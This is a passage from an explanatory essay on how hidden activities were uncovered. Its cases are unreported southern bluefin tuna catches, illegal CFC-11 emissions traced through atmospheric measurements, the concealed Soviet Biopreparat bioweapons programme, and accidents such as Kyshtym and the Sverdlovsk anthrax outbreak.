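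Japan and Australia had each accused the other of exceeding its limit, and a parallel review examined Australia's tuna farms. Japan admitted to a much smaller excess than the market estimates indicated. In CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season* (2006), Japan reported catching 7,855 tonnes that season, 1,790 tonnes over its allocation. The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006) reports that in October 2006 Japan accepted a cut in its annual quota from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes for five years from 2007.

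Outsiders still cannot check the full calculation, because the commission published the main results in its meeting reports but kept the review itself confidential. In 2024 its secretariat was still recommending that the public catch table leave out the estimates of unreported catch (CCSBT 2024).

### Which boats caught the missing tuna?

The market figures did not show who had caught the fish, or where or when. The commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners took a substantial share. They also needed to know whether the boats had caught the extra fish on hooks they had reported, because they judged the health of the stock partly by how many tuna the fleet caught per thousand hooks. If the boats had, the true catch rate was much higher than the logbooks showed.

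Observers' records did little to support that explanation. To account for all the missing fish, boats in the legal fishery would sometimes have needed catch rates two or three times as high as they reported. Observers recorded slightly lower rates than the captains of the same boats did, and boats without observers reported much the same rates. In New Zealand waters, where nearly every boat had an observer in later years, catch rates were no higher than elsewhere. The scientists nevertheless considered it most realistic that 25% to 75% of the unreported catch came from reported fishing by the main Japanese fleet.

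Polacheck and Davies consider two other possibilities. Boats may have fished out of season, since official seasons covered at most 36% of the days on which registered boats could have fished. Or they may have caught southern bluefin in a part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan never closed to tuna fishing, and logged it as bigeye. In some years in the 1960s, this area supplied more than three-quarters of Japan's reported southern bluefin catch. Reported fishing there rose sharply after the 1989 cut, but reported southern bluefin catches stayed low. Fishing there was extensive enough to explain all or much of the missing tuna. Logging the fish as bigeye would have been relabelling, since the quota did not cover that species.

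### What vessel tracking can add

A surveillance flight in December 1996 provided direct evidence of fishing in a closed area. The crew spotted at least 50 longliners in a prime southern bluefin ground that Japan had officially closed. Forty were Japanese, several were Korean, and they could not identify the rest. But the flight covered a limited area on a single day, so it could not show how much tuna the boats had taken.

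Satellites can now repeat that kind of search far more often. Many ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, a radio device designed to prevent collisions. It broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed, and satellites can pick up the signal. A longliner moves differently when setting and hauling its lines than when travelling, so analysts can often infer from its track that it was fishing. However, the crew can switch the transponder off or make it broadcast a false identity, and many smaller boats don't have to carry one. A signal can also be missing simply because reception was poor.

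Satellite radar can detect a ship without its crew's cooperation. It sends out microwaves, which metal hulls reflect strongly, and it works at night and through cloud. Small wooden boats are harder to detect. Analysts match each detection with the AIS signals from the same time and place, and a hull without a matching signal is a vessel that was not broadcasting. Cameras sensitive to faint light can detect squid boats, which hang bright lamps over the water to attract their catch, but cloud can block the view and longliners have no such lamps.

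In the tuna case, satellite tracking might have caught boats that fished in closed waters, but it would have revealed much less about boats that fished legally in the eastern Indian Ocean and wrote "bigeye" in the logbook. Satellites also cannot weigh the catch in the hold. Analysts can estimate the total catch by multiplying the number of boats by the days they fished and an assumed daily catch, but the estimate depends on that assumption. A hundred boats fishing for 50 days would take 5,000 tonnes at one tonne a day each and 10,000 tonnes at two. If the daily figure comes from logbooks, it may also be false.

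### How the tuna commission checks catches now

After the 2006 review, Japan gave each boat its own quota and required crews to tag every southern bluefin. Boats could land the fish at only eight ports, where officials inspected every landing. The commission now collects tag numbers, weights and export documents from all its members. Its staff compare these with third-party records of the same fish from Japanese customs.

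Records can disagree even when nobody is hiding fish. According to CCSBT's *Secretariat's Japanese Market Analyses 2025* (2025), export documents listed 5,418 tonnes of fresh Australian tuna in 2024, while Japanese customs recorded only 703 tonnes. Most of the difference appears in the customs figures as frozen tuna, and the secretariat thinks that people have been entering frozen fish as fresh by mistake. With fresh and frozen fish combined, the gap falls to about 870 tonnes.

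Undocumented catches would tend to make the customs figure higher than the exporter's documented figure. For South Korea, the customs figure was 177 tonnes higher in 2024 but about 300 tonnes lower in 2019. From 2019 to 2024 as a whole, the customs total was only about 4% above the documented total, so delays in shipping or paperwork could explain much of the annual difference.

Customs records don't cover tuna that Japanese boats land in Japan, because those fish are not imports. The secretariat therefore also looks up tagged fish from the markets and compares their weights with the weights members reported. It concludes that the reported catches are reasonably accurate. The check works only if the tags stay on and stay readable. Surveyors could read 99% of the tag numbers on Australian fish in 2023 but only 60% by 2025, probably because fishers were attaching the tags to a soft part of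 the fin that tears easily.

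## How did air measurements expose hidden gas emissions?

Gas that escapes from a factory mixes into air that anyone can sample, so scientists have been able to check what countries report under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The clearest case is CFC-11, which manufacturers used as a refrigerant and to make insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2006, and the treaty required all of them to stop by 2010. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen after 2012.

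### How fast should a banned gas disappear?

Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the ozone. The gas lasts for about 50 years, so roughly 2% of it breaks down each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). The concentration falls more slowly than that because old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11. In 2008 these products held about 1.42 million tonnes of the gas, which scientists call the bank. The treaty limits production, so leaks from the bank don't violate it.

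The yearly change follows from a simple equation:

change in the amount in the air = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

For example, if the air held 6 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 60 years, sunlight would destroy 100,000 tonnes a year. If the only emissions were 50,000 tonnes leaking from old products, the amount in the air would fall by 50,000 tonnes, or about 0.8%. If measurements instead showed a fall of only 35,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 65,000 tonnes, 15,000 more than the old products leaked.

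The figure of 65 thousand tonnes depends only on the air measurements and the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere, so it doesn't rely on what anyone declares. Working out how much of it came from new production is harder, because that requires an estimate of how much gas remains in existing products (the bank) and how fast it leaks.

Scientists expected emissions to fall as the bank emptied, making the concentration decline 1.5 to 2 times as fast after 2002. Instead, it fell by a steady 0.85% a year until 2012, and by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues calculated that average emissions had risen from 54 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67 thousand in 2014–2016.

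The team worked mainly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which collects air in flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites. Detecting such a small change in such a large stock requires very precise measurement. The uncertainty in the global average was at most about 0.1%, but even that corresponds to up to 3 thousand tonnes of emissions a year.

### Ruling out other explanations

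A change in the winds could also slow the decline in CFC-11 without any new emissions, by carrying less of the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. The researchers were still asking whether this could be the cause when they presented the slowdown at conferences in 2016.

The researchers ran atmospheric simulations with recorded weather to test whether winds could explain the slowdown. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one, so winds could not explain the whole slowdown. But winds might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions of 13 thousand tonnes a year, so the actual increase could have been as small as 6 or 7 thousand.

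The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres was stronger evidence that emissions had increased. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more. After 2012 this difference grew by about 50%, but it did not grow in any simulation with constant emissions.

Old products probably weren't leaking fast enough to explain the measurements, even if builders were demolishing more insulated buildings. The share of their CFC-11 that leaked each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Developed countries used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, so faster leaks should have raised their emissions first, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small and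 thought the factories would capture most of the gas.

Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii helped locate the source of the extra CFC-11. Each autumn the observatory receives air from East Asia, which emits large amounts of two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane. Levels of these two gases had risen and fallen together at Mauna Loa every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it, and that the extra emissions came at least partly from East Asia.

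### Asking the factories

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, searched for the companies using CFC-11. The Nature paper appeared on 16 May 2018, and by 25 June EIA's *CFC-11 Production in China* (2018) described illegal producers and users that its sources had found in China. EIA published its full findings in July in *Blowing It* (2018). It told a meeting of the treaty's members that it had surveyed 21 companies in ten provinces, and that 18 had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam.

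Factory owners and operators said they knew CFC-11 was illegal but that it was cheap, UPI (2018) reported. Traders told EIA that some companies made their own and others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations, which were undeclared sites in the terms used for other cases.

People rarely confess to a crime they haven't committed, so the interviews are good evidence that these companies used the gas, but weaker evidence of the scale of its use. EIA calculated that the companies' reported level of use could explain most of the extra emissions, but only if the practice was common across the industry, as the executives said. EIA's *Montreal Protocol Must Adapt Fast to Crack Down on Illegal Ozone-Killer CFCs* (2018) reports that laboratory tests in November 2018 confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples the companies had provided. The tests could not show how much the industry as a whole was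 using.

China's own investigation also found illegal production and use, and a plastics industry association urged companies to boycott the illegal chemicals, as EIA reported. But Chinese inspections in late 2018 and 2019 uncovered much less production than the air measurements implied.

### Following the wind backwards

In May 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues) narrowed down the source. It used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to receive plumes of polluted air before they disperse.

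A wind model traces each sample of air back over the land it crossed. Researchers then look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces all the readings. Say Monday's air spent two hours over province A and one over province B, and Tuesday's air spent one hour over A and two over B. The station reads 7 units above the background level on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. If each hour over a province adds an amount proportional to its emissions, then:

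2A + B = 7
A + 2B = 5

The solution is A = 3 and B = 1, so province A emits three times as much as province B. A single reading could not have separated the two provinces, so the method needs many samples and changing winds. Real calculations involve far more regions, and an error in the modelled winds can cause emissions to be attributed to the wrong place.

CFC emissions from eastern China were about 7 thousand tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* attributes the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. The increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions.

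Emissions had fallen sharply by the time the next results appeared in 2021. The global figures below combine two measurement networks and correct for changes in the winds, so they differ slightly from the 2018 estimates.

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69 | About 15 |
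| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

In 2019, CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa stopped rising and falling with those of the other industrial gases. This change came before the end of the year, so the pandemic cannot explain it. The most likely cause is enforcement in China and elsewhere, but production may have started to fall before the scandal broke. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, declined one to two years before emissions of CFC-11.

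If the concealment began in 2013, when emissions started to rise, it went undetected for about five years. Production could have begun earlier, since foam releases its gas slowly.

### Why the total was easier to find than the culprit

CFC-11 lasts long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere, so a dozen remote stations can measure the global total wherever the gas was emitted. Finding the source requires a station that measures the plume before it disperses. Gosan and Hateruma can do this for eastern China, but their readings contain little information about emissions farther west. A factory there would add to the global total without appearing on emission maps based on those readings.

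Much of the rise still has no known source. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, summarised by NOAA, researchers had identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions. Treaty members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed adding stations, particularly in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they took no decision because they could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries.

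Even a perfect map of emissions might not identify the producer, because a factory can sell CFC-11 to a foam maker in another province, where some of it escapes. The carbon tetrachloride suggests that CFC-11 was also made in eastern China, not just used there to make foam.

The amount produced is also much less certain than the amount emitted. Foam traps much of the gas, so estimates of unreported production in 2013–2018 range from 25 to 100 thousand tonnes a year. By 2020 this production had added between 90 and 725 thousand tonnes to the bank of trapped gas, which will leak for decades. The treaty regulates production, so the air measurements proved that the declared figure was wrong but did not establish the true one.

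### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Factories can capture and destroy it, and China and India, which dominate HCFC-22 production, had promised to reduce their emissions. But measured emissions reached a record 15.9 thousand tonnes in 2018. EIA's *Chemical Nightmare* cites an estimate by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel that emissions in 2019 were 17.2 thousand tonnes, about eight times the 2.2 thousand expected from countries' reports.

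A small error in the reported share of HFC-23 destroyed can produce a gap this large. A factory that generates 1,000 tonnes emits 10 tonnes if it destroys 99% of the gas, but 100 tonnes if it destroys only 90%. Atmospheric measurements cannot show whether a manager who reported 99% had switched off the incinerator to save money or had trusted a faulty meter. Unreported HCFC-22 production could also contribute to the gap.

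The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC-23* examines the possibility that some HFC-23 forms in the air. The industry group EFCTC argues that the panel overestimated how much forms this way from newer refrigerants, and puts the amount below 17 tonnes in 2022. If that is right, this source is about a thousandth the size of the 2019 gap.

The discrepancy was still unresolved in November 2026. Treaty members encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on observations, and asked the panel for more analysis.

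Measurements closer to a factory can narrow down the possible sources of a gas, but they can't establish what anyone knew about the emissions. EIA's *F-Gases at the Fenceline* (2023) describes tests of the air outside two American chemical plants. Near Honeywell's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, the group detected several gases missing from the plant's recent mandatory reports. EIA suggested that the company might be unaware of the emissions or might be failing to report them.

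### Methane and the trouble with averages

Aerial and satellite surveys of oil and gas fields have often found higher methane emissions than official inventories list. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so an instrument overhead can measure how much of the gas lies below it. Analysts combine that measurement with the wind speed to estimate how fast the gas is escaping.

To compile an emissions inventory, officials or companies often count equipment and multiply by an average leak rate. This works badly when a few faulty sites cause much of the pollution. Suppose an inventory assumes that each of a field's 1,000 wells leaks 1 kg an hour, for a total of 1,000 kg an hour. If ten wells each leak 100 kg an hour and the rest leak 1 kg, the true total is 1,990 kg an hour, almost double the inventory figure.

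A single survey flight is a poor guide to a year's emissions, because the aircraft may pass over during a brief release of gas or miss one that starts an hour later. Repeated flights can show that an emissions inventory is too low, but a company that counted its wells correctly and used the prescribed leak rate has concealed nothing. To show concealment, an investigator would need evidence such as a maintenance log in which staff recorded leaks before the company reported emissions based on the average leak rate.

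## How did the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme?

The germs in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme mostly stayed inside closed buildings, whereas CFC-11 escaped into the air. Western governments learned the programme's size mainly from two senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. The ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease, but the treaty sets no limit in kilograms. Under this rule, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a warhead.

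The convention has no inspection system. Members have made a political commitment to submit yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on their defensive research and any past weapons programme, but nobody routinely checks these declarations.

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the late 1960s, and in November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up its own. The Soviet government opposed the British proposal until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to build a new generation of these weapons to between 1969 and 1971, so the government decided to violate the ban at about the same time as it accepted it.

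Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States had really disarmed, according to Davis (1999) in *Nuclear blindness*. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggest that American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake by spreading false stories about a secret American programme after 1969. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that they think Soviet officials increased anthrax production partly because of these stories.

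### The civilian cover

In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, set up an organisation later known as Biopreparat. It looked like a civilian producer of medicines and other biological products, but a general ran it and the Ministry of Defence ultimately controlled it. Davis counts 52 sites and estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them.

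Biopreparat's research centres included the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad and a microbiology institute at Obolensk, near Moscow. It had factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk in Russia and at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Other sites built fermenters or weapons test chambers, and some were only workshops or garages. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed 50,000 or more people at its height, though other estimates are between 30,000 and 40,000. The Ministry of Defence probably employed another 15,000 people at its own biological weapons sites.

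The cover was convincing because some of the civilian work was real. Biopreparat recruited through the science academies and the health ministry, and its scientists had skills a drug company would also have wanted. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, also saw that if microbes could make poisons to replace traditional chemical weapons, the state could hide production in the pharmaceutical industry.

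Few employees could have described the whole programme. One institute might do the early research and pass it to another for development, and sometimes several institutes competed on the same problem. Work on weapons against people had the code name Ferment, while weapons against crops and livestock came under Ekology. According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions, such as how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. They learned some of this from military scientists while working or relaxing with them.

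### What a satellite could not see

A fermenter is a closed tank where microbes multiply in a warm liquid full of nutrients. A factory can use one to make vaccines, antibiotics or bacteria for a bomb. Satellite photographs can show the building, its fences and its power supply, but not which microbe is in the tank or what the operator intends to do with it.

Seeing the tank might not settle the question either. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) reports that all the Russian sites British and American teams visited could have served peaceful or military purposes. The more suspicious features were indoors and included chambers for testing airborne germs, space for weapon-filling lines, and stronger containment than the current work required.

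The kind of balance check that inspectors use for plutonium also doesn't work for bacteria, because bacteria multiply. If a gram of bacteria doubled in weight every hour, and had enough nutrients and tank space, it would weigh 2^20 grams, or about a tonne, after 20 hours. An inspector who had accounted for everything except that gram would have missed enough to grow a tonne. A state with seed cultures and suitable factories therefore doesn't need a large stockpile. The Soviet Union had plans to produce huge quantities of several agents quickly if war approached.

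Biopreparat's leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive, so they wanted small, mobile units that could produce germs and fill weapons without foreign inspectors or enemy bombers finding them.

### Suspicions before 1989

Western governments had reason to suspect the Soviet Union long before the first defection. The United States formally raised Soviet violations of the treaty in a report to Congress in January 1984, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). But in 1979, the year of an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous".

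Davis blames this complacency on what he calls nuclear blindness, the belief that only the size of the explosion mattered. After 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and many people who understood biological weapons retired or changed jobs. President Nixon's announcement that year had also left the impression that America's biological weapons had never worked well, when in fact the country could produce 650 tons of agent a month. Officials who thought such weapons were useless had little reason to suspect that a rival was spending heavily on them.

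This explanation comes from one of the specialists who wanted governments to take the threat more seriously, so it may be unfair to the officials who doubted them. Those officials had little evidence besides buildings of unclear purpose and an outbreak with a disputed cause.

### What the defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989. He could explain what the buildings were for and how the institutes were connected, and he revealed that the programme was much larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

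Britain and the United States took the allegations to Moscow, and President Mikhail Gorbachev invited them to visit the suspect sites. His offer had no conditions at first, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to visit Western sites in return. In January 1991 a joint British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat. Both the visit and the accusation behind it were secret at the time.

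The Soviet hosts restricted what the visitors could see and deceived them about the work. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was one of the officials who took part. He moved to the United States in 1992, became known as Ken Alibek, and later confirmed that the Soviet side had used deception before and during the visits. He knew more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole because he had helped to run it from the centre.

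On 11 April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, acknowledged the Soviet programme. He ordered an end to the offensive work and said publicly that the programme had violated the treaty. Kelly credits the Western inquiries with encouraging Yeltsin to admit it. The admission came 17 years after the treaty took effect and about three years after Pasechnik told the British government about the programme.

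### Why the trilateral process collapsed

Yeltsin's admission left open whether the work had stopped. On 22 August 1992, the British and American governments protested again after receiving more information from a defector. Russia, Britain and the United States then began the trilateral process, a series of talks and visits meant to resolve the doubts.

It began with a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992. British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, which deeply frustrated the observers.

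The visiting teams were entitled to see only four Russian sites, which they visited in October 1993 and January 1994. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the location. The Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the visitors could enter the neighbouring buildings only by giving up a visit elsewhere. The teams were supposed to give 24 hours' notice, but Kelly writes that the Russian sites had clearly prepared.

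Even so, they found signs of weapons work since 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, including large-scale production in buildings designed to withstand attack. The evidence supported the defectors' accounts, but Kelly says there was no "smoking gun".

Russian teams visited three American sites and one British site in early 1994. At a former weapons plant in Vigo, Indiana, they found dilapidated equipment from the 1940s. They suspected Evans Medical in Liverpool of making anthrax, but it had only packaged a vaccine for British troops. The drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets, admitted the Russians to Vigo and another site only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened.

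The return visits allowed Moscow to make accusations of its own and shifted attention away from Russia's programme. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their past weapons work in April 1994, but Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. The talks then stalled over military sites and facilities in other countries. By the mid-1990s the programme was also competing for attention with disputes that looked easier to resolve. In April 1996 Russia's foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart and got no reply, which Kelly treats as the end of the process.

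The American drug industry remained hostile to inspections. Kelly thinks this was one reason the United States rejected a draft agreement to verify the convention in July 2001. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends a permanent body to assess compliance, using remote surveillance and some on-site measures.

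### The military sites that stayed closed

The visits never reached the Ministry of Defence's institutes. Grey Dynamics' *Sons of Biopreparat* lists four main facilities that Russia never opened to official American or British investigation, in Sergiev Posad, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), Kirov and St Petersburg. Kelly considered these military institutes so important that he regarded Biopreparat as peripheral to the programme, supplying expertise and a respectable front.

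In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department concludes that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. According to the department, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and has never declared its military sites in its yearly submissions. The department also cites expensive renovations at Sergiev Posad, where Soviet scientists once developed viruses as weapons.

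New construction by itself is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Satellite images described in NTI's *Risky Business* are consistent with a high-containment laboratory, but a country could use one to develop vaccines. The site's commander has called it the backbone of Russia's biological defences, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly declarations in which Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. The American report is stronger evidence that Russia has been secretive than that it is making weapons now, because the public text describes no particular weapon or production run.

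Russia denies any violation. A statement carried by Embassy Life in April 2024 said that the country consistently follows the whole convention. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have also contradicted Yeltsin by claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

Moscow accuses Ukraine and Western countries instead. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia's Defence Ministry cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories studying the germs that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. But the Biological Weapons Convention allows peaceful research on dangerous germs, so a map of where it happens is not evidence of a weapons programme.

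### How well did the Soviet Union keep the secret?

The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and foreign governments suspected it existed. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that nobody outside knew its full scale until two senior insiders, Pasechnik and Alibek, exposed it. Pasechnik defected about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Most employees knew too little to reveal much. The large number of sites may even have made the cover more believable, since a real biotechnology industry would also have needed institutes, factories and equipment makers.

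The record therefore better supports the view that the programme's scale, at least, stayed secret for most of two decades. This was partly due to Soviet skill and partly because Western governments had cut back the staff who might have discovered more.

The military institutes have kept their secrets even longer. According to Zilinskas, none of the officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken publicly about it, except to deny that it existed or was offensive. The 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas also lacks their testimony, because the Soviet scientists and managers interviewed for it came from Biopreparat. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, says the book draws on these interviews, Central Committee papers, and declassified British and American documents.

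Defectors' accounts need checking, because defectors may exaggerate to please their hosts or repeat rumours as facts. British and American officials compared the accounts with satellite images and other intelligence, then used the accounts to plan the visits. Kelly found that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they covered. His descriptions of other sites became more credible as a result, but remained untested by those visits. In 2002 Western experts still disagreed considerably about how large and important Russia's programme was, and whether it was active or dormant.

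Claims about military plans are particularly hard to assess because Biopreparat's scientists often knew of the plans only second-hand. Davis, for example, writes that before 1985 the Soviet Union had long-range missiles with plague warheads ready to launch, but he cites no document or test.

Even the relative size of the two parts is unclear. Davis's estimates of staff numbers imply that the military sites employed fewer than a quarter of the workers, whereas Zilinskas describes the military part as the larger and more important one. Davis and Zilinskas may be measuring different things, but outsiders cannot check while the institutes and their records remain closed.

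## What did accidents reveal about hidden programmes?

Moscow could keep inspectors out of its military institutes, but no government can control where a damaged ship will need a dock or where the wind will carry a leak. On 19 August 1936, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was returning home from Tangier when its forward aviation fuel tank exploded. The ship diverted to Gibraltar, a British naval base, for temporary repairs, according to Destinations Journey's *Italian Heavy Cruiser Gorizia*.

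The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, not counting fuel. Italy presented *Gorizia* as a 10,000-ton ship, but it weighed 11,712 tons, about 17% over the limit. A floating ship pushes aside its own weight in water, so anyone who can measure the hull and see how deep it sits can calculate the ship's weight and subtract the fuel. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and naval staff at Gibraltar could easily tell that the ship was far heavier and better armoured than its published specifications. They reported this to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome.

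The accident gave Britain its evidence less than five years after *Gorizia* entered service, yet no public proof followed.

### The waste tank at Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant that made plutonium for Soviet weapons near Kyshtym in the Ural Mountains. The Soviet Union first admitted this in June 1989. It said the explosion had spread radioactive particles over about 400 square miles and forced 10,000 people to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

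Rumours reached the West much sooner. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a catastrophic accident, but connected it with weapons tests. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, also mention a 1959 Austrian report of a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in England, wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded near Kyshtym. He said the explosion had killed hundreds of people and contaminated probably more than a thousand square miles.

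To support his claim, Medvedev used published Soviet research on how radioactive substances move through plants, animals and soil. He reasoned that Soviet ecologists would have done fieldwork in such a large contaminated area, and he inferred where they had worked from the species mentioned in their papers. Suppose a paper measures radioactive strontium in fish from an unnamed lake and also lists the local plants and birds. If those species live together only in the southern Urals, the lake is probably there.

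Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, had driven through the area in about 1960. He remembered a sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and a landscape with no people, herds or crops, where only the chimneys of destroyed houses remained. He added that he knew of the explosion only from what local people had told him.

Scientists at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory then applied Medvedev's method to more than 150 Soviet papers. In *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1979) concluded that there was indeed a large contaminated zone.

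Soran and Stillman, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, agreed that the zone existed but blamed it on years of carelessness rather than a waste accident. In their account, cooling water from leaky reactors had polluted the Techa River since at least 1953, fumes from the plant's chimney had killed trees and grass, and the wind could have spread dust from a dried-out waste pond. The authorities might have moved the villagers away from the river and burned their houses to stop them from returning, which would explain Tumerman's chimneys.

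Much of this was reasonable, and the river does seem to have been contaminated before 1957. But the Soviet admission showed that Medvedev was right about the explosion, although the official figure for the area was less than half his. The ecology papers were good evidence that the land was radioactive, but much weaker evidence of how it became so.

### Why did governments that knew stay silent?

In 1977 an American citizens' group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain CIA files on the accident. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that the group accused the agency of keeping its knowledge secret for nearly 20 years. An obvious suspicion was that the CIA had wanted to protect the American nuclear industry.

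The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director, gives this suspicion some support. Advisers had proposed publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo recommended against this, partly because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear safety and waste storage, and the CIA could "get caught in the middle".

However, the same official called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and dismissed most of the released intelligence reports as exaggerated or whimsical hearsay. So the CIA had reports of the disaster, but at least some of its specialists did not believe the explanation that turned out to be correct. The memo was also written 21 years after the explosion, so it can't show why the agency kept quiet in the 1950s and 1960s.

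Los Alamos also had an interest in the outcome. Soran and Stillman wrote at the request of the US Department of Energy, and they acknowledged that Medvedev's claims bore heavily on how America should dispose of its own waste. This doesn't prove that they were biased, but they rejected the explanation that was more awkward for their sponsor.

Eden may have kept silent because he judged that a quarrel with Italy would do more harm than the extra tonnage. Doubt about the tonnage is a less likely reason, since the staff at Gibraltar could examine the ship itself.

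### Anthrax downwind of a military site

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. American agencies believed that a military laboratory had released the spores. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals.

Several facts made the meat story credible. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. During the outbreak, officials put up posters about uninspected meat, and confiscated and burned it at checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented their account in the United States, attributing 79 of 96 cases to eating contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, attended with three of his later co-authors. They thought the account was plausible but wanted more evidence about the victims.

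Meselson had been asking for years to bring independent scientists to the city, and they arrived in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team rebuilt the list of victims from other sources, including a government list for compensating bereaved families, gravestones and interviews with relatives.

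They first had to find out how the victims caught the disease. Local pathologists still had notes and specimens from 42 autopsies. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported damage typical of inhaled anthrax in all 42, chiefly bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes of the chest. Only nine had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines.

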